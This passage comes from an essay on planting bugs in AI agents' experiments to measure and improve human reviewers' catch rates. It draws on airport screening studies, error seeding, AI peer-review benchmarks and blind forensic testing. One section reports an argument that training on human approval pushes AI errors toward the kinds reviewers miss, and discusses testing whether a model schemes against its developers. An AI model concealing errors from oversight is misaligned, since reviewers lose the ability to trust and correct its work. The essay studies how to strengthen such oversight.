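A reviewer on the invented team checks 20 experiments a month. At a planting rate of 3%, close to the airport's, the reviewer would see an average of 0.6 planted bugs a month and take almost 14 years to see 100. By then, the reviewer would probably have left the job, and the agents and their errors would have changed.

Settling for fewer bugs makes the score much less reliable. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted their data well. If a test has reliability r, a test with k times as many items has reliability:

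kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If scores based on 100 bugs have a reliability (r) of 0.7, scores based on 20 bugs (k = 0.2) have a reliability of about 0.32. About two thirds of the variation between reviewers' scores would then be due to chance, and a reviewer would need almost three years to encounter even those 20 bugs.

The airport figure may not apply to reviewers, because reliability depends on how much people differ. Screeners have similar training and do similar work, while one reviewer may know a great deal about data splits and another very little. Suppose reviewers' true catch rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and all bugs are equally hard to catch. Then about 23 bugs per person would be enough for a reliability of 0.7. Planting that many in live work would still take more than three years, so it would be unwise to rank individuals on their scores from ordinary work.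 Practice sessions with ten bugs each would reach that number much sooner, but the scores would only show how well reviewers do on announced tests.

The whole team encounters six planted bugs a month, so it reaches 20 in a little over three months and 100 in about 17. If reviewers catch 12 of the first 20, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 81%. With 100 bugs, the margin of error shrinks from about 21 points to about 10. A team could therefore learn within a few months that it misses most planted bugs, but it would need years to confirm that a new checklist had raised the catch rate from 60% to 65%.

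These margins cover only chance. They don't measure whether the planted bugs were easier to catch than real ones, and planting more of the same bugs would not measure it either.

### Estimating how many real errors remain

Software engineers have a simple way to turn a catch rate into an estimate of the errors nobody has found. They call it error seeding and usually credit it to the computer scientist Harlan Mills. Suppose a team plants 20 bugs and reviewers catch 12 of them, while also finding 9 real errors. If reviewers find real errors at the same 60% rate, the 9 they found are 60% of the total:

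real errors = 9 × 20 / 12 = 15

About six real errors would then remain. Somebody has to confirm that the nine are genuine, because false alarms would inflate the total.

The estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. The catch rate has a margin of error of 21 points, so the total could be anywhere from about 11 to 23, before allowing for luck in how many real errors the reviewers found. The assumption is the bigger problem. If real errors are half as easy to find as planted bugs, reviewers catch only 30% of them, and the same nine errors imply a total of 30. That would leave 21 errors hidden instead of 6, and the drill's results wouldn't show which figure was right.

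It helps to calculate the estimate separately for each kind of flaw. Suppose reviewers caught 9 of 10 planted data leaks and 3 of 10 planted unsupported conclusions. The overall rate is still 12 out of 20. But if three of the nine real errors they found were leaks and six were unsupported conclusions, the separate estimates are about 3 leaks and 20 unsupported conclusions, for a total of about 23 real errors instead of 15.

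Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that training concentrates AI errors among those that reviewers tend to miss. Developers train models partly on human approval, so models learn not to make the mistakes people notice, but may even be rewarded for the ones people overlook.

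Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 50 of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. Training then removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, which leaves 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second. Reviewers would find about 9 of these 50 errors, or 18%. If the planted bugs are still split evenly between the two kinds, reviewers will catch 50% of them. The team will then divide 9 by 0.5 and estimate that there are 18 real errors when there are 50.

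Something similar could happen without any training on human approval, if agents check their own work and remove the obvious errors before a person sees it. An organiser could give candidate bugs to the agents first and plant only those they miss. The planted bugs might then be harder to find than real errors, but this would exclude bugs that reviewers would never see in practice.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Their example is an agent testing whether a model will scheme against its developers. The agent names the file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model detect the test. Someone writing bugs for a drill probably wouldn't think of this one. Reusing agents' past errors would help, but only if someone had already noticed such a mistake.

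The paper is an argument and does not measure how often any of this happens. It is mainly about tasks that have no clear criteria for success, such as judging what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Bowkis and his co-authors cite writing experiment code as a task with clear criteria, although they add that this involves many small judgment calls. They also accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. The seeding estimate is therefore probably more trustworthy for data leaks than for unsupported conclusions, and it may get worse as agents improve.

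The random deep audits described earlier could test this assumption. If they kept finding several times as many errors as the seeding estimate implied, the team would know that its planted bugs were too easy to catch. The test would take a long time, because the invented team's auditor finds only about four errors a year.

### What people and AI reviewers miss

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested whether experts noticed errors planted in an AI's output. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first on their own and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. They told participants that the AI's scores could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with them.

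The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the scores that were about right. In signal-detection terms, that gives a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, meaning they could tell good scores from bad ones reasonably well but were reluctant to object. Part of that apparent reluctance comes from the researchers counting an error as caught only when an expert rated their agreement with the AI 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

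The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing an AI score that was about right. They had already watched the videos and committed to a score, so keeping it was often the right choice when the AI was wrong. A reviewer who starts from an agent's finished write-up has no earlier judgment to rely on.

The way Dong and colleagues chose the errors shows how planted bugs can end up easier than real ones. They altered 34 scores but dropped 8, because they kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video and on which the experts' consensus was clear. This was sensible, since it would be unfair to score reviewers on an error that nobody can verify. But one of the biology videos contained a real error, which placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of the cell cycle. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially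 correct when they first watched it, and one said they didn't know enough to judge. The AI system flagged the error. A drill that includes only flaws its reviewers are able to find would leave out mistakes like this.

Other studies have tested AI reviewers on papers with planted errors. These studies can't show what people would catch, but they can help show how hard it is to write good bugs. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors, drawn from 62 categories, in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the models found the errors immediately, and Litvak needed several attempts to make a set that was hard enough. In the final version, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30.

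Litvak made errors that were harder to catch by deleting material as well as changing it. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The medical write-up that leaves out the other 29 versions has the same kind of flaw. Organisers may neglect omissions because people more naturally think of a bug as something added, but a drill without omissions would not test for a kind of error that is probably common.

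Omissions also show a limit of error seeding. Litvak considers estimating real errors by category, so that if reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, there are ten times as many real errors of that type as they found. He points out that this fails when nobody catches any, because finding zero real errors with a catch rate of zero is consistent with any number of errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms or read every altered paper to check all 100 planted errors by hand, and he stresses that nobody knows how well his errors match those in real papers.

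A better test varies how obvious the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had language models insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors had three levels of obviousness, which they call subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a figure that differs slightly between the abstract and the text, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. They also gave each reviewer clean copies of the papers to see how often it raised false objections.

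Every capable system found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Bug planters could also grade their bugs by how hard they are to spot, because a 60% catch rate means little if the difficulty is unknown. Separate rates, such as 95% for blatant leaks and 25% for subtle ones, would give the team a much better idea of where reviewers struggle. These grades don't measure how much harm an error does. A one-line leak can be very hard to see and still reverse the conclusion, while an impossible percentage may be a typing mistake.

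### When the reviewer uses an AI assistant

Many reviewers will ask a language model to look over an experiment before or while they read it. Their score then depends on the model and on what they ask it to do. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. They found the following shares of the 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers:

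| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Given the same short request, the best and worst models were more than 50 points apart. New models will change the ranking, but gaps this large could easily hide the differences between human reviewers. If a team using Claude Opus 4.7 improved its instructions to the model, its catch rate might rise from 44% to 72% without anybody reading more carefully.

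To separate the reviewers' contribution from the assistant's, the organiser can run the assistant alone on each altered experiment, with the same instructions that reviewers use. If the assistant catches 60% of the bugs alone and reviewers catch 75% with its help, the reviewers are adding something. If they catch only 50% with its help, the reviewers must be dismissing some correct warnings. The register should record the model's version and the instructions, and the team should treat scores from before and after a change to either as separate series.

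The organiser also has to decide how many objections a reviewer may raise. One of the models that Litvak tested produced 704 comments on ten papers, and a reviewer who pastes in 70 comments per experiment will hit many planted bugs by accident. The best model that Xi and colleagues tested found 19.2% of the planted errors when they counted only its top three guesses about where an error was, and 39.1% when they counted its top ten. A fair rule might be to credit only the few objections that the reviewer calls serious enough to change the conclusion.

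The assistant's warnings also need checking. For most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean papers were clearly false. But two thirds of the leading systems' objections to the mathematics in the machine-learning papers were clearly false. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing false objections may also dismiss a correct one.

A reviewer using an AI assistant could also score well even if the assistant shares a weakness with the model that ran the experiment. If the same model does both jobs, it may overlook its own kind of mistake, and Bowkis and colleagues expect shared training to make errors more alike across AI systems. Bugs written by a person would not reveal this, because the assistant might find them easily. Using a different model for the review should help somewhat. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 errors,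 compared with 71 for the best one alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

The organiser can also plant a flaw in the assistant's output. Dong and colleagues put errors into the AI's scores and left the videos unchanged. In the medical experiment, the organiser could leave the leak in the code, delete the assistant's warning about it, and see whether the reviewer still checks the data split.

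## How many bugs to plant

The planting rate is the share of reviewed experiments that contain a planted bug. It determines how quickly a team collects scores, but it may change how people review. Planting more bugs makes flaws more common, which could weaken the prevalence effect and help reviewers catch real errors too. It could also lead them to object to sound experiments, or to look only for the kinds of bug the organiser tends to plant.

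Buser and colleagues report that airports generally project false threats onto 1% to 4% of bags, so the 2.9% at the airport they studied was typical. At a rate of 3%, the invented team would review six planted bugs a month alongside its ten real errors. At airports, by contrast, real bombs are so rare that nearly every bomb a screener sees is a false one.

### How often people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, see-through objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a run of 4,000 pictures, 1% of which contained a tool, they missed 41%.

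People often missed a rare target even when more than half of the pictures contained something to find. They missed a target 11% of the time when it appeared in 44% of the pictures, 25% when it appeared in 10%, and 52% when it appeared in 1%.

Data from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search bags for illegal items, show the same pattern at much lower frequencies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind the report, found that detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so going from one in 1,000 bags to one in 100 helped about as much as going from one in 100 to one in ten.

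"Serious error" covers many kinds of mistake. Serious errors affect 5% of the hypothetical team's experiments, but if there are 20 equally common kinds, each affects only 0.25%, and a reviewer would see a given kind about once every 20 months.

Training doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of mammograms read during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the same effect in 125 new screeners.

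*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity (how well people tell targets from non-targets) from criterion (how much evidence they need before they report a target). When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence. Their criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and it rose more when the drop in prevalence was larger. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The 1.8 is probably an overestimate, since smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

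### An ideal reviewer

A simple model shows why a careful person might behave this way. In it, each experiment leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Sound experiments produce an average level of −1 and flawed ones an average of +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the reviewer's sensitivity is 2. Some sound experiments therefore raise more suspicion than some flawed ones. The reviewer knows how common flaws are, considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad, and objects whenever a flaw is more likely than not.

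If 5% of experiments are flawed, the odds against a flaw are 19 to 1 before the reviewer has read anything. To overcome those odds, the reviewer needs a level of suspicion that is 19 times as likely to come from a flawed experiment as from a sound one. If p is the prevalence, that level is:

criterion = ln((1 − p) / p) / sensitivity

At 5% prevalence, the criterion is ln(19)/2, or 1.47. Flawed experiments average only 1, so the reviewer lets most of them through. The table shows what would happen if the whole invented team reviewed like this and the organiser planted bugs only in sound experiments.

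| Planting rate | Prevalence | Criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Real errors caught, out of 10 | False alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 8% | 1.22 | 41% | 1.3% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.55 | 67% | 6% | 6.7 | 9.1 |

Sensitivity is 2 in every row, so these reviewers get no better at telling flawed experiments from sound ones. They catch more errors only because they object on weaker evidence.

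Planting bugs helps the team catch more errors, but it can also increase the total number of mistakes, counting both missed errors and false alarms. Without planting, the team makes about eight mistakes a month. At a planting rate of 20%, it makes more than 12 on the experiments without planted bugs. The extra catches are worth having only if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. In research it usually is, because a false alarm means someone has to take a second look, while a missed error can end up in a paper.

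But a reviewer could allow for that without planted bugs. A reviewer who works at 5% prevalence and considers a missed error just over six times as bad as a false alarm will use the same criterion as the reviewer in the bottom row. A team that only wants its reviewers to be more suspicious could start by telling them it doesn't mind false alarms.

In this model, planting bugs makes a bigger difference to weak reviewers. An ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 1 catches fewer than 1% of errors at 5% prevalence, because the evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh the low prior odds of an error. At 25% prevalence, the same reviewer catches about 27%. Real reviewers may not know how common errors are, and they don't weigh every experiment with the same care. They are unlikely to flag errors so rarely, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

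### From images to experiments

The experiments above used pictures that people judge in seconds. Reading code and logs for 90 minutes is probably different, for several reasons.

Some of the misses in laboratory searches happen because people get used to pressing the "no target" button when targets are rare, and sometimes press it before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer and found that they often caught their own mistakes. Wolfe's group later tried a similar correction with simulated baggage, which is harder to search, and it reduced misses less. Reviewers who have to write a verdict with reasons are unlikely to miss many bugs by reflex.

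Feedback may matter more. Caruso and colleagues found a larger change in criterion when people were told after each image whether they had been right. They also describe studies of face matching and road hazard detection in which the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback, and a study of cancerous blood cells in which people's criteria did not change significantly without it. When targets are rare, people who get feedback are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find, so they learn to expect nothing.

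Without feedback, people in some classification tasks can shift in the opposite direction and begin to count borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. After a long run of sound experiments, a reviewer might likewise start to treat an untidy plot as a serious flaw. Reviewers of experiments rarely find out whether their verdicts were right, so they may be more prone to this error than screeners in a laboratory, and less prone to the prevalence effect.

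On the other hand, a long review gives people more time to lose concentration. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of displays, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not help much, because a person whose mind is wandering isn't applying any criterion.

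In a study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants seemed to become less alert after a correct task. This is only a hint, because the comparison was small and the study did not vary how common bugs were. Expectations probably do affect reviewers, since someone whose last 30 experiments were sound has less reason to check the data split again. The size of the effect on research teams is unknown, and a team should not expect the laboratory miss rates to apply to its own work.

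### Constant rates, random rates and bursts

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce the prevalence effect in 2007, including making people respond more slowly, having two people search together and adding common targets alongside the rare ones. The only one that raised the catch rate for rare targets was using short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback on each image. The bursts also increased false alarms.

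The 2013 study tested a burst on the new airport screeners. They first completed three blocks without feedback, in which at most 5% of the images contained a threat. The burst was the next block, in which half of the images contained a threat and the screeners learned whether they had been right. When threats became rare again and the feedback stopped, the screeners caught more threats than before the burst and were more willing to report them.

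*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets need to come in a burst. In the study, 102 student volunteers looked for a T among Ls on 250 ordinary screens, 10% of which contained a T. Half of the students also saw a burst of 50 extra screens midway through, 25 of them with a T. The others saw 50 extra screens scattered at random among the ordinary ones, all with a T. Both groups caught more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra screens, and neither method was clearly better.

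In another of their experiments, in which people looked for either of two letters, planting raised the catch rate for ordinary targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. The planted screens helped even when people got no feedback on them, apparently because people came to expect more targets. False alarms stayed below 2% throughout. Becker and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that planting improved sensitivity and didn't only change the criterion, though they acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate either. If the false-alarm rate was 1.5% without planting, a change in criterion alone could explain the extra catches while raising false alarms only to about 2.3%, an increase that would be easy to miss.

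The planting rates in these experiments were far above those at airports. Planted screens made up 17% of all screens in the first experiment and 25% in the second. The invented team would have to alter 33 to 50 of its experiments a month to match those rates. A constant rate of 3% is enough to estimate the team's catch rate over several months, but it would raise the prevalence of bugs only from 5% to 8%. There is little reason to expect that increase to make reviewers noticeably more alert.

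Whatever the rate, the organiser should decide at random for each experiment whether to plant a bug, so that catching one gives a reviewer no information about the next experiment. If every reviewer gets exactly one planted bug a month, a reviewer who finds it in the first week knows that the rest of the month's work contains none. With a 3% chance for each experiment, a reviewer who checks 20 a month has a 54% chance of meeting no planted bugs that month and a 12% chance of meeting two or more.

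The organiser could also vary the rate of planted bugs, say from 1% one month to 8% the next, to stop reviewers from learning what to expect. But if how common bugs are affects how people review, their catch rate would change even when their skill hadn't, making it harder to tell whether a new checklist had worked.

A team could instead create bursts outside its ordinary work. The practice session described earlier, with bugs in ten of 20 extracts, has the same 50% prevalence as the bursts in the laboratory, and the organiser can give feedback on every extract. The benefit may not last, though. In the study of airport screeners, the test for a benefit came right after the burst. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also found that prevalence and feedback in one block affect decisions in the next. But a reviewer may not see a real error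 until three weeks after a practice session.

A team with hours to spare might do as well by giving some experiments a second reviewer as by planting bugs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, extra images with a known answer, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. But the evidence on second readers is mixed. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed in 2007, though Becker and colleagues cite one later study in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect. With only a second reviewer, the team also can't measure how many errors both people missed.

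### Paying for planted bugs

Planting can also give reviewers a reason to try harder. Bastani and Cachon warn that rewarding people for correct results costs more as the AI improves, and Yin and colleagues calculate how quickly the cost grows. If the reward rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment has to grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. With any other reward based on correctness, it has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, assuming that people value each extra dollar equally. When p falls from 5% to 1%, the first minimum becomes five times as large and the second about one and a half times as large.

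Their solution is to make some of the AI's outputs wrong on purpose. On each task, with probability ρ, the employer makes the AI give an incorrect answer and pays the person a bonus b for correcting it. The person knows ρ and b but can't tell which tasks carry the bonus. Ordinary tasks pay no bonus, so the person's expected bonus doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate.

In the same simple case as before, where an effort of e costs the person ½e² and gives them a chance e of correcting an error, the expected payoff is:

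ρbe − ½e²

This is largest when e = ρb, so effort equals the planting rate times the value of the bonus. An employer who wants an effort of 0.6 needs a bonus worth 20 at a planting rate of 3%, or 6 at a rate of 10%. The expected bonus per task, ρbe, is 0.36 in both cases, because the employer pays the larger bonus less often.

In the earlier dollar example, an effort of 0.8 cost the reviewer $32, so each unit here is worth $100. The bonus for catching a planted bug is $2,000 at a 3% planting rate and $600 at 10%, and either way it averages $36 per experiment. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, an employer who rewarded correct results instead would have to pay $1,200 on 98% of experiments to get the same effort.

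A team spends the same on bonuses at both rates, but planting at 10% means creating more than three times as many wrong outputs as planting at 3%. Yin and colleagues include a cost for creating each one, which favours planting bugs rarely and offering large bonuses.

Yin and colleagues also derive the best planting rate for one particular job, in which people label data so that the employer can estimate an average. More planting makes people work harder, but the labels on planted items add nothing to the estimate. If b is fixed, w is the basic pay per task, and creating the wrong outputs costs next to nothing, the best rate is:

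ρ = (√(w² + wb²) − w) / b²

With basic pay of $100 per task (w = 1), this gives a rate of about 14% for a $600 bonus and 5% for a $2,000 bonus, which shows that the right rate depends on what happens when somebody catches a bug. These rates aren't recommendations for a research team, because it wants to find errors in every experiment and may have to review the altered ones twice.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations with data from an election survey and a protein study. It reached the same precision as the alternatives for about 70% to 80% less money. The simulated workers followed the model's assumptions exactly, so these results don't show how real people would respond.

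People respond to rewards in search tasks, but their expectations about what they will find may limit the effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets were worth more, but prevalence had the stronger effect when it conflicted with reward. A bonus also can't do much about mind wandering that reviewers don't notice. Money may not be necessary, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a benefit from people's own motivation.

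Reviewers may also dislike risk. In the model, a 3% chance of $2,000 is as attractive as a 10% chance of $600, but many people would prefer the more likely bonus. If a reviewer valued money in proportion to its square root, the expected bonus at 3% would have to be more than three times as large as at 10% to be equally attractive. Yin and colleagues allow for risk aversion in the general version of their model.

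The model also assumes that reviewers know the planting rate. An employer can announce the rate, but reviewers may not act on it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations about how common targets are affect search differently depending on whether they come from experience or instructions. A reviewer who hears that 3% of experiments contain a planted bug, then goes three months without earning a bonus, may conclude that reading carefully doesn't pay.

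The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that reviewers can't recognise the planted bugs. Suppose half of them have a giveaway, such as an odd file date. A reviewer can collect the bonus on those without reading anything, so careful reading helps them earn bonuses only on the other half. With a bonus that should produce an effort of 0.6, the reviewer's best choice is now 0.3, and the team pays about $39 per experiment instead of $36.

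Yin and colleagues' version also has no false alarms. If reviewers earn a bonus for finding planted bugs and lose nothing for wrong objections, they can earn more by objecting to everything. Besides limiting how many objections count, as described earlier, the organiser could penalise objections to sound work.

Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on false threats, and that European Union rules prescribe extra training for those who score below a threshold. They did not test whether these consequences make screeners more careful. Research teams that dislike cash bonuses could offer recognition instead, which would have the same effect in the model as long as reviewers value it.

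### When planted bugs outnumber real errors

At a planting rate of 20%, the hypothetical team would review 40 planted bugs a month and only 10 real errors. An ideal reviewer would treat every flaw alike and catch more of both, but people seem to learn which flaws to expect.

Becker and colleagues showed this by having people look for two letters, T and O, that were equally rare on ordinary screens. When every planted screen contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. The more often a letter appeared on the planted screens, the larger the benefit. Eye tracking showed that on screens with no target, people tended to look first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain the benefit. The 2007 experiments found a similar result with more realistic images. When people also searched for water bottles, which appeared in 44%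 of the images, they were no better at finding guns, which appeared in 1%.

Letters on a screen are much simpler than flaws in an experiment, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples from one broad category would help people find its other members. Still, a research team runs the risk that if most planted bugs are data leaks, reviewers will open the data split first and spend more of their 90 minutes there. They may catch more real leaks but fewer unsupported conclusions, even as the drill's results improve every month.

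The obvious remedy, planting many kinds of bug, is hard to use at a low planting rate. With ten kinds at a rate of 3%, a reviewer on the invented team would see each kind about once every 17 months, which is probably too rarely to keep any of them in mind. A practice session could include all ten in an afternoon.

The organiser may also need to plant unfamiliar flaws more often than familiar ones. In *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and for anything in a broad category at the same time. When the category targets were the rarer type, people missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific objects. The gap closed only when the category targets were four times as common as the specific objects. A reviewer who checks for leaks while also looking for anything else wrong has a similar job, and will probably miss more of the other flaws than the leaks.

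Very heavy planting can also make reviewers report flaws that aren't there. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) cites a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People became more willing to report a target, the opposite of what happens when targets are rare, and their false alarms increased. No team would plant at that rate in ordinary work, but a practice session with a bug in every extract would come close. Reviewers would learn to expect a bug every time, and the organiser would have no bug-free extracts on which to count false alarms.

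Reviewers may also stop reading once they have found something. If the organiser plants bugs in 20% of experiments at random, without checking them first, about two of the ten experiments that contain real errors each month will also get a planted bug. Reviewers who catch the planted bug and move on will miss the real error. At 3%, this overlap would occur about once every three months. Checking each experiment before planting a bug in it would prevent the problem, but at 20% the organiser would have to check 40 experiments a month.

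Heavy planting also makes the score harder to interpret. The ideal reviewer catches 67% of planted bugs at a planting rate of 20%, but only 32% of real errors when no bugs are planted. A team that planted heavily for a month and then stopped could report the 67% for the rest of the year while its reviewers went back to missing about two-thirds of real errors.

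## What reviewers are told and what they consent to

Paying reviewers to catch planted bugs only works if they know the organiser plants them, but telling them exactly which experiments contain bugs leaves them nothing to detect. How much a team chooses to disclose affects what the scores measure, how hard reviewers try and whether they trust the people running the test.

### Four levels of disclosure

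The organiser can tell reviewers nothing, tell them that some experiments will contain planted bugs, tell them the planting rate as well, or mark each experiment that contains a planted bug.

Telling reviewers nothing gives the cleanest measure of their ordinary work, but only until the organiser reveals the first planted bug, because word would soon spread through the team. The organiser could postpone every reveal until the end of a trial, but then reviewers would get no feedback during it and false results would stay in the files for longer. Secrecy also gives reviewers no reason to try harder, because they don't know about the test. When they do find out, they have good reason to feel tricked.

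Reviewers who know that a programme exists know that any experiment might be a test. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners knew that the software was monitoring them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, forbids any sign that a false threat is coming or has appeared until the software shows its message afterwards. People may score better when they know they might be tested than they would without a programme, but a team that plans to run drills permanently wants to know how people review while the programme is running.

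Some evidence suggests that concealing the individual tests matters. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories received some samples labelled as tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, both missing things that were there and reporting things that weren't. Labelled tests alone would therefore have overstated their accuracy on routine work.

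Announcing the planting rate lets reviewers check that the organiser is keeping to it, and Yin and colleagues' payment scheme assumes that reviewers know it. But reviewers can also use the rate to estimate how likely a flaw is to be real. The invented team has ten real errors a month and, at a planting rate of 3%, six planted bugs, so about 63% of the serious flaws are real. At a planting rate of 20%, only 20% would be real, and a reviewer who knows this may assume that any leak they find was planted. Announcing a low rate can also reassure reviewers too much, because at 3% someone who misses 40% of planted bugs would miss one only about once every four months. Announcing a maximum, such as "never more than 5%", would tell reviewers how much of their time might go on tests without giving them the exact rate.

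Telling reviewers which experiments were altered removes the deception, but the test then no longer measures ordinary attention, since a reviewer who knows that a script contains a leak will keep looking until they find it. Marked experiments can still be useful for teaching. Practice sessions usually leave them unmarked. Reviewers know that they are in a drill and may know that half of the extracts contain a bug, but not which half.

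### Houston's disguised test cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has run disguised tests since 2015 and says so publicly. In a press release, the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said that analysts in five sections did not know whether they were doing real casework or taking a test.

The centre's Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, makes up the cases. Hundl and colleagues explain that for a drink-driving case, its staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and remove the supplier's label. They add a form with an invented name and driving licence number, and a case number from the police's own records system. The kit then goes through the police property room like any other. Analysts recognised some early tests because the handwriting was too neat, so the staff started writing more messily,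 sometimes with the wrong hand.

A few people outside the division also know about the tests. Analysts can see who requested each examination, so several police officers agreed to let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer each time, in case an analyst calls with a question. In the firearms section, managers prepare the evidence themselves. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes case managers, who stand between analysts and the people requesting the work, as a precondition for blind testing. Research teams often have no such intermediary, so a reviewer could expose a planted bug with one message to the experiment's owner or one question to the agent that ran it.

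By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases and recognised 51 of them as tests. In 40 of the 901, firearms examiners knew they were being checked, so the fairer figure is 51 out of 861, or about 6%. Analysts recognised 11% of the tests in the seized drugs section and 3% in toxicology. In one case, two analysts who worked near each other received samples of the same substance and noticed that their readings were almost identical. One firearms examiner thought that a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that the case was a test, although she had never handled it.

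The count covers only the tests that analysts reported. To encourage reports, the centre gives a gift card for a correct guess and charges $1 for a wrong one. Analysts must explain their reasons, which the Quality Division uses to improve its disguises. Hundl and colleagues say this scheme made analysts hyperaware of the programme. If the card were worth $10, a guess would pay off on average whenever the chance of a test was above one in 11. A research team that copied the scheme would be paying reviewers to look for signs of a test, such as odd file dates, which is a different skill from finding leaks. The organiser could reduce this problem by waiting until the reviewer had submitted a verdict before asking whether the experiment seemed to be a test.

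The centre judged all 901 results satisfactory. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the cases asked a routine question with a known answer and contained no planted mistake, and because "satisfactory" is a broad category. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false matches or false exclusions in 51 firearms cases. But examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs that matched and 74% of the pairs that did not, and the centre accepts that answer if it is technically justified. The invented team would have the same problem if it gave reviewers credit for writing "needs further checks" on every altered experiment.

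The most useful results led the centre to change its procedures. In one test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work, so the centre added a third check. In another, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in what was supposed to be pure cocaine, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample. Reviewers of experiments also need a way to contest a score, since the organiser's answer may be wrong.

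These accounts come largely from the centre's own staff. They are good evidence that a laboratory can disguise tests after announcing that it will run them, but weaker evidence that analysts like the programme.

### Testing Linux maintainers without consent

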